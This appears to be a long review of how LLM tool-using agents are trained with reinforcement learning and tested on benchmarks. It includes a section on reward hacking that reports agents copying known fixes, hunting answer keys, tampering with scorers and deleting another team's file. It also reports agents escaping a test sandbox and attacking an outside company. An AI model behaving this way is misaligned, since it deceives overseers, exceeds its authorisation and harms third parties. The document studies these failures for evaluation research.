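Models that have already learned to reason at length have the opposite problem of rarely using their tools. When Cheng and colleagues gave Python to a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind, it made almost no calls, and its accuracy on a set of hard math problems fell from 66% to 58%. Yu and colleagues put a similar 4-billion-parameter model straight into reinforcement learning, and its tool calls dropped to nearly zero. How GRPO assigns credit may help explain this. If a model is better at reasoning than at using tools, its attempts with tools fail more often, so training makes tool calls rarer and gives the model less practice with them.

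Kang and colleagues measured this imbalance in models that work with images and can search the web, run Python or zoom in. Even after fine-tuning, the models used a tool in only about 30% of their attempts, and this share hardly changed during GRPO. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every attempt with a tool failed. The corresponding figure for attempts without tools was 25%.

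Suppose two of eight attempts use a search tool and both fail, while three of the other six succeed. Each failure gets an advantage of about −0.77. The update then discourages the decision to search, even if that decision was sound and only the search terms were bad. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about searching.

Kang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the reasoning that led to a failed call and sample new versions of the call and everything after it. If any of these succeeds, the original reasoning gets credit for a success. The new versions form their own group, so the model also learns which calls worked. Tool use rose by 28 percentage points during training with this method. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on nine tests, a modest gain over the 60.5% it reached with ordinary GRPO. On a subset of four tests, the method scored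 53.9% and ordinary GRPO scored 51.9%. Simpler remedies did less well than the method on this subset, with 52.4% for GRPO with twice as many attempts and 50.8% for GRPO with a bonus for calling tools.

### A complete recipe

Cheng and colleagues describe their whole process, from choosing problems to testing the final models. They started with two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, that could already reason at length but rarely used tools.

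For the fine-tuning data, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve about 347,000 math problems with Python. They kept the problems on which this teacher did much better with Python than without. In a trial with the smaller model, this selection raised accuracy on HMMT 2025, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, from 69.6% to 75.0%.

Training only on trajectories with tools lowered the model's accuracy on hard problems without tools from 54.3% to 34.1%. In one attempt, it wrote Python code it could not run, invented the output and reasoned from that, then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Mixing in trajectories without tools brought accuracy back up to 49.0%. Cheng and colleagues also removed trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens, leaving 65,000 trajectories for training.

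Cheng and colleagues then had to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Early on, the larger model called tools often but with little benefit. Later its calls became useful, and after that it began to copy incidental habits of the teacher, such as the length of its responses. They found that the most accurate fine-tuned model is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. When they tried starting it after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data, training collapsed in the runs that began after 1 and 16 passes, even though the model was more accurate after 16 passes than after 8.

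Cheng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 4,325 problems, mostly from competition books and puzzle sites. They chose problems that a strong DeepSeek model had solved in fewer than six of eight attempts. Their own models made eight attempts at each problem, with up to 128 tool calls per attempt. Training ran on 64 Nvidia H200 chips. The reward depended only on the final answer, with no bonus for calling tools, because they expected the difficulty of the problems to be enough to make tools worthwhile. They used each batch of attempts for a single update, since training collapsed when they made four updates per batch.

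Before training, the smaller model scored 82.5% on AIME 2025 without tools, and the larger one scored 88.8%. After training, they scored 96.7% and 99.2% with Python. When Cheng and colleagues took Python away, the trained models scored 79.2% and 89.2%, close to their original scores, so the gain on this test came almost entirely from learning to use the tool.

### What a reward for the outcome leaves out

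An outcome reward depends only on the result, so two attempts with the same correct answer get the same reward, even if the thoughts in one of them are false. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct trajectories with correct answers and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% of correct answers from reasoning alone. Reinforcement learning on outcomes would have strengthened the flawed trajectories along with the sound ones. Similarly, a trick that passes the tests gets the same reward as a real bug fix.

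Scoring the steps doesn't necessarily make a model's thoughts accurate about why it acts. DeepTool leaves thoughts unscored by design. MiniMax rewards well-structured reasoning, but a well-structured thought can still give the wrong reason for an action.

The same applies to the limits a user sets. If a user asks a programming agent not to touch a certain folder and the agent edits it anyway, its reward stays the same as long as the tests pass. To discourage such edits, developers have to check for them and lower the reward.

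Outcome rewards can train an agent not to ask the user questions. Suppose a request has two possible meanings and the agent can't tell which the user intended. If it guesses, it gets a reward of 1 about half the time. If it asks, its message contains no tool call, so a simple harness ends the attempt and the reward is 0. The successful guesses have positive advantages and the questions have negative ones, so the agent learns to guess. An agent that asks can get the reward only if the training environment includes a real or simulated user who answers, so that it can finish the task.

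## How are these agents tested, and what do the scores measure?

Researchers test agents on benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with an environment for the agent to act in and a rule for scoring the result. The first benchmarks for tool use mostly checked whether single tool calls had valid syntax and the right arguments. As Hu and colleagues describe, later benchmarks score whether the agent completes a whole task, and some recent ones also check whether it follows safety rules along the way.

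### The four tests behind ReAct

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two sets of questions and two simulated environments, all in text.

| Test | What the agent sees | What it can do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | A question | Search, lookup and finish, as in the Colorado example | Share of answers that exactly match the reference |
| FEVER | A factual claim | The same three actions | Share of correct labels: supported, refuted or not enough information |
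| ALFWorld | A description of a room and the result of the last command | Household commands, such as going to a desk or picking up an object | Share of goals reached in 134 games, set in rooms that the training games don't include |
| WebShop | A shopping request and the text of the store's pages | Search, click on products and options, buy | How well each purchase fits the request, and the share of 500 requests it meets in full |

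Both question datasets include supporting passages, but Yao and colleagues withheld them so that the model had to remember the facts or look them up.

WebShop uses two scores because a purchase can be partly right. Suppose a user wants a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. If the agent buys one with drawers for under $140 but in a black finish, one score gives partial credit and the other counts the purchase as a failure.

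Exact matching can count correct answers as wrong. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's HotpotQA answers that were scored as wrong, and judged that 29% were right but worded differently from the reference. Some reference answers were also out of date.

### What newer tests ask agents to do

SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from open-source software. In one task, a user of the astronomy library Astropy reports that a function gives wrong results when one model contains another, a bug that the developers fixed by changing a single line. The agent receives the report and the code, and can read files, edit them and run programs. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never saw. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, and SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks.

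Terminal-Bench covers other work at the command line. In an early task, the agent has to build the Linux kernel from source code, make it show a custom message at startup, and prepare it to run in an emulator. Scripts check the state of the machine afterward.

WebArena tests web browsing on working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map. In one task, the agent has to plan a short driving route through all of Pittsburgh's art museums and save the order of visits in a code repository. OSWorld tests agents on a whole desktop, where they look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, for example to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent transactions.

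BrowseComp tests persistence in searching. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. One asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. (It's Plastic Man.)

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline and has to follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions that the agent can't see. A customer might ask to change a flight on the cheapest type of ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, and the agent has to refuse even if the customer insists. The benchmark checks whether the company's database ends up as it would if the agent had handled the request correctly. Its successor, τ²-bench, also gives the customer tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer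 through fixing their phone's data connection.

### Where the scores stand

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, compares models from three companies on many of the newer tests. The scores below for SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified come from *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page on gentic.news, which collects results.

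| Test | Best score | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 2026 | Nearly saturated; OpenAI no longer reports it |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 2026 | OpenAI no longer recommends it |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | 2026 | A harder version exists |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Not saturated |
| OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2026 | Above the human score of 72.4% |
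| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Not saturated; gives partial credit |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Close to saturated |

The four models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 87.4% and 91.5% on BrowseComp. The new versions of Terminal-Bench and OSWorld leave more room for improvement. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra spends about 40 minutes on each OSWorld 2.0 task.

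OpenAI's tables don't include WebArena or τ-bench. When WebArena came out in 2023, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. On τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks.

The newer models announced in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* have probably broken some of these records. But a model that leads the benchmarks can still fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

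### One success, or success every time?

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the two soon move far apart:

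| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | More than 99.9% | 17% |

Pass@k suits work where somebody can recognize a good result. A programmer, for example, can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes the tests. But an airline's agent gets only one attempt with each customer, and a wrong refund costs money even if three other attempts would have gone well. τ-bench introduced pass^k for this reason.

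Real attempts aren't independent in this way, because some tasks are harder than others. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs function. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of its tasks in a single attempt. The formula predicts 96.2% within four attempts, but the model reached only 68.7%. It evidently failed some tasks almost every time, so more attempts didn't help much. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four.

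When failures cluster like this, pass@k is lower than the formula predicts and pass^k is higher. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both measures, whatever k is.

Researchers therefore estimate the two measures task by task. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Because only two attempts failed, every choice of four contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. The benchmark score for each measure is the average of its estimates over all tasks.

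### The harness is part of the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules by playing. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that these changes don't specifically target this test.

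The same model therefore gained 37 points from its harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness controls, among other things, which earlier reasoning the model can still read and what happens when the context fills up, which helps explain the gain. A score is hard to interpret unless the harness is named. Testing models in a common harness gives a fairer comparison between them, while a score from the developer's own harness is a better guide to what its customers will get.

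Some benchmarks rank combinations of model and harness. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests eight of them on private code from real companies, so the agents can't find the solutions online. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, another software test. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one task can move the score by up to ten points.

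Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. For the FrontierCode test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions similar to those in Codex, such as avoiding unrelated cleanup and following the project's conventions. OpenAI also lists each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a user with the default settings may get worse results.

The harness affects safety scores as well. OpenAI has an internal test of computer use with tasks chosen to provoke harmful mistakes. Auto-review, a feature that can refuse an action before it runs, lowered the failure rate on this test from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

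### When the tests are wrong

A benchmark's tests can reject an agent's working solution. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement, reports an audit of the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

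Those percentages amount to about 82 of the 500 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it failed 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. A model could do that without having seen the problems in training, since a flawed test still accepts some solutions. But OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because training had given them details that the tests required and the task descriptions left out. Part of a high score may therefore come from remembered training data.

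OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later retracted the recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 as broken, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

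Some tests depend on details of the code that the description leaves out. For example, if a hidden test calls a function by a particular name, a working fix under another name fails. Other descriptions omit a requirement or point the agent toward the wrong behavior. These faults make scores too low. Tests that cover too little of the requested change make scores too high, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the review with AI agents did.

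### Passing by cheating

Outcome scores, like outcome rewards in training, can be the same for a fix the agent wrote itself and one it copied from the internet. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes an audit by the company Cursor of 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. A second model read the trajectories and judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two runs in which this succeeded and 16 in which it failed.

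*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflates scores. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited every trajectory. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. A prompt that listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

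Other audits found lower rates. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found agents that used leaked solutions or tricked the grader. Kouremetis cites a rate of 0.3% from the center's parent agency, NIST, for one set of hacking exercises. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. The Decoder reports that its rates for five models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. The audits' rates aren't directly comparable because they used different tasks and definitions, and some counted all runs while others counted only successful ones.

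The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

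| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top could easily change. The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large for them to swap places.

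Ordinary scores don't show this gap. In OpenAI's tables, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.7%, yet in Gray Swan's scenarios one cheated more than four times as often as the other.

An agent's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing agents alone may therefore underestimate cheating in teams.

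Agents that cheat on a test can do damage outside it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, with difficult or impossible tasks. In runs without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

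### Tests without a supervisor

Most of these benchmarks don't let a person step in during a task. An agent that finds a bug report ambiguous can't ask its author what they meant, although the people who fixed the original bugs often could. OpenAI points out that many of the reports came out of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors. Some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken might be solvable if the agent could ask one question and get an answer.

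The simulated customer in τ-bench answers the agent's questions but takes part only in the conversation. It can't inspect the agent's tool calls or block one before it runs, as a supervisor could.

The scores therefore mostly measure how well an agent works alone. An agent that solves fewer tasks alone might be the better choice when a person is watching, if it reports problems early and takes correction well. Few benchmarks test this, though InterruptBench sends the agent new instructions partway through a task, and Collaborative Gym has a person and an agent work on a task together.

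## Does reasoning between actions make agents more successful?

Reasoning between actions usually makes agents more successful when a task is long and each result can change what the agent should do next. On short tasks the gain is small, and an agent that reasons may skip a tool call it needed.

### ReAct's own comparisons

Yao and colleagues tested one model with prompts that differed only in which parts of the worked examples they kept. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

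| Test | Answer only | Reasoning only | Actions only | Both (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | – | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | – | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld scores are for the best of six prompts, so they overstate how well both methods typically perform. But ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and its worst prompt scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without thoughts. Agents without thoughts failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of what they had already done. In WebShop, thoughts helped the agent match a messy product page to the request, though human experts still did much better, at 59.6%.

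On the two question sets, adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points. These tasks take only a few searches, so the agent has much less to keep track of than in ALFWorld's long games.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether any running commentary would have helped as much. They wrote ALFWorld examples in the style of Inner Monologue, with thoughts that only described the state of the environment and what remained to be done. The best of these prompts reached a 53% success rate, against 71% for ReAct. With these prompts, the agent often misjudged whether it had finished a sub-goal and had trouble working out where an object was likely to be.

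HotpotQA is the exception, since ReAct did worse there than reasoning alone, and slightly worse than answering straight away. Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories to find out why, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong answers from each of the two methods that reason. The wrong answers had these causes:

| Cause | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
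| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

Searching removed the invented facts, but after a useless search result, the model had trouble recovering and forming a new plan. Yao and colleagues also think the fixed order of thought, action and observation made the reasoning less flexible.

ReAct and chain-of-thought reasoning fail in different ways, so combining them helped. One combination started with ReAct and switched to chains of thought if it had no answer after seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 separate chains. It scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 33.4% for the chains alone. The other combination started with the chains and switched to ReAct when fewer than half of them agreed on an answer. It scored 64.6% on FEVER. Acting is most useful when the model doesn't already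 know the answer, and disagreement among its own answers is a rough sign that it doesn't.

### Do the thoughts have to come between the actions?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct's success has little to do with its thoughts. They tested this on ALFWorld by changing only the worked examples in the prompt. One version gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single thought at the start. Another replaced them with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task. A third took both examples from a different type of household task. The table gives success rates in percent.

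| Model | Standard ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the agents' performance depends on how closely the examples resemble the task, not on the placement or content of the thoughts. The results for the three GPT models fit this conclusion well. All three did better with the thoughts at the start, and placebo thoughts worked about as well as real ones or better.

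Claude Opus was an exception. It had the best score of the four models with the standard prompt, and both changes lowered its score. One drop, from 56.6% to 50%, could easily be chance, because Verma and colleagues ran Opus on only 60 games and the difference is four games. But with placebo thoughts it won 18 games instead of 34, which is too large a drop to dismiss and suggests that the content of the thoughts affected this model's performance. Verma and colleagues report this drop but leave it out of their general conclusion.

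The GPT models may have been too weak at the task to benefit from their thoughts. The action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that often fails to turn a thought into a valid command may do better with fewer thoughts between actions. The version with the thoughts at the start doesn't test a plan made without feedback, because the agent still acted one step at a time and read each result.

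The strongest result is in the last column, where both examples came from another task. No model won more than 7% of its games there, even though the household tasks share most of their actions. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1.6% but did not lower GPT-3.5 Instruct's. These models were evidently copying much of their behavior from the examples.

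Models trained to reason don't need sample thoughts in the prompt, so they can't fail in quite this way. None of the four models in the study had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about models that have. But a trained model might depend in a similar way on how closely a task resembles its training tasks, which is harder for outsiders to check. The placebo test is also still useful, because when writing thoughts raises a model's score, the cause could be their content or just the extra computation.

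### Switching reasoning off

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) removed one means of reasoning from a working agent system. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. They turned off the built-in reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 and gave it a "think" tool, which only records a thought. Five agents looked for patterns, and others used their findings to write a program that applies the rule.

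Removing the think tool from the agents that wrote programs lowered the share of 400 puzzles solved within two answers from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop of 5.75 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.0). It also cut the cost per puzzle by 32%, from $0.25 to $0.17. The agents that looked for patterns kept their think tool, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of all the reasoning in the system. Moghe and Chin also note that they can't separate the benefit of a private place to think from that of writing more tokens.

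Forcing an agent to think is less promising. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) found no consistent improvement when agents that serve users had to call a think tool before every step. Moghe and Chin's agents could decide when to use their think tool, just as ReAct's agents decided when to think in ALFWorld.

Reasoning can also determine whether an agent checks the data before answering. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 with reasoning off answered 24% of the questions in one data-analysis test without using any tool. This fell to 8% with medium reasoning effort and 3% with high effort. More reasoning made little difference to its successor, GPT-5.5, which still answered 78% of the questions without a tool at high effort.

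In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on in different parts of a system. The system's orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, plans the work and gives subtasks to other agents that search the web, run code or read files.

| Where reasoning is on | GAIA | MuSiQue | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.7 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
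| Only in the sub-agents | 15.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Only in the orchestrator | 23.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Everywhere | 24.8 | 15.0 | 55.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. GAIA's practical questions often need several tools, and MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several documents. Reasoning in the orchestrator helped most, and it added only 0.6 seconds per question because the system made fewer tool calls. Reasoning in the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds.

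The biggest gain was on AIME's math problems, but with its reasoning on, the orchestrator stopped using tools there and solved the problems in its reasoning. That gain therefore isn't evidence that reasoning between actions helps. On MuSiQue, where the system still had to search, the orchestrator's reasoning raised the score by only three points, or six questions out of 200.

Individual trajectories show how reasoning helps and how it does harm. One question asked what a character says in an online video. Without reasoning, the orchestrator called a video tool that didn't exist 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it noticed that there was no such tool and found the line with one web search. But in other cases, reasoning led the orchestrator to:

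- work out a calculation itself and get it wrong, when running code would have given the correct answer
- write a search query that favored what it already believed, and so miss the answer
- decide that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

*CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complex constraints, found similar problems in larger models. Most models improved with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one task, Opus without reasoning adjusted its query after a failed search and found the answer. With reasoning, it changed several parameters at once on each attempt and never found a combination that worked. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), where agents judge the work of other agents, DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse with reasoning on.

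Reasoning seems to help least with physical movement. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested models that see through a camera in a simulated home and move by choosing distances and angles. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 reasoned before each action, they got better at describing the scene and planning a task, but worse at walking up to an object and turning to center it in their view. Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple movements, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that choosing an angle depends on judging an image precisely, which reasoning in words may not improve.

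Most of these experiments switch off the planning before the first action along with the reasoning after each result. They show that reasoning helps some agents, but not how much of the benefit depends on reasoning between actions.

### Turning the effort up

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort but only 73 at extra-high effort, because it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

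This doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per setting. When they examined repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

The effect on cost is clearer. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, raising effort from low to extra-high multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Higher effort also took more time in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of computer use. On five tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed at both low and high effort, it took 1,291 seconds per task at low effort and 3,024 at high effort.

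But turning reasoning off can cost even more. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning effort. Running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much, mainly because it used more input tokens.

Part of the gain from higher effort can also come from the agent looking up the answer more often, as it did on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's original environment left the official fixes in the code's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

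A test can also fail to show a real benefit of reasoning. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks and got the same score at every level. The model already had full marks at the default setting, so more reasoning could not raise its score. The two points missing from a score of 29 out of 31 on one task came from faults in the test.

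### Too much reasoning, and too little

In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) tried to measure how often agents reason for too long or stop too soon. They had GPT-4.1 label each trajectory as over-reasoning, under-reasoning or adequate. On the math problems of MATH-500, it labeled 89.4% of Phi-4-reasoning's trajectories and 68.0% of Qwen3.5-4B's as over-reasoning. Phi was more accurate (92.4% against 87.6%) but took more than twice as long to write its answers.

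On GAIA, the same Phi model reportedly had the opposite problem, under-reasoning in 62.4% of its trajectories. This figure is doubtful because Mia and Amini limited each final output to 4,096 tokens, and Phi hit that limit in 164 of 165 tasks. Many of its answers were incomplete, so Phi may often have been counted as under-reasoning when it was cut off while still reasoning. The same small Qwen model chose the tool calls in every setup, so the study mainly compares how models reason about a final answer rather than between actions.

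Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), who built a harness for many different models, give a more useful account of the two errors in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. An agent that reasons too little explores superficially and repeats calls, while one that reasons too much makes assumptions about its environment instead of checking them. Their remedy is a prompt that encourages the agent to test its ideas with tools. For Claude models, a target such as 50 or more tool calls worked well. Gemini and Grok often made empty calls to reach the same target, so Gupta and colleagues just told them to use tools as much as possible.

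### Does old reasoning still help?

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that retaining earlier reasoning consistently improved M2's results, especially in software engineering and long searches. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), however, found that deleting all past reasoning raised a different agent's average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut its input by 63%.

That gain may not be reliable. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens cut the input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44%. Small changes to the context evidently led the agent to act quite differently, and 80 tasks are too few to average this out. The two results may also differ because M2 was built to use its old reasoning.

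Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, deleted old reasoning more selectively. They had a model mark passages the agent could do without, such as repeated plans. Removing these during the run cut Kimi K3's reasoning by 41% to 46% with little effect on its success. The main exception was a separate experiment on MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use, where cutting marked passages after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. This may be because an early plan looks redundant before the agent has begun to carry it out.

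### When reasoning between actions pays

The clearest gains come when the agent can't know in advance what its actions will do. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), an agent works through five tasks in a row. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.1 Pro increased the average number it completed from 3.40 to 5.00. In a version where the tools drift, the average rose from 1.25 to 4.90. Tokens per completed task hardly changed, because better reasoning avoided failed searches.

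The agent also has to reason at the right moments. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested this with visual puzzles that an agent solves by acting on them. The stronger models didn't reason more overall, but they saved more of their reasoning for the hard puzzles. Weaker models reasoned for almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones. Raising the effort level helped only some models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level.

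More reasoning doesn't help much if the agent has misunderstood what it may do. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, which is within the margin of error. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. An agent needs to know that changing nothing is acceptable, and it may not work this out by thinking longer.

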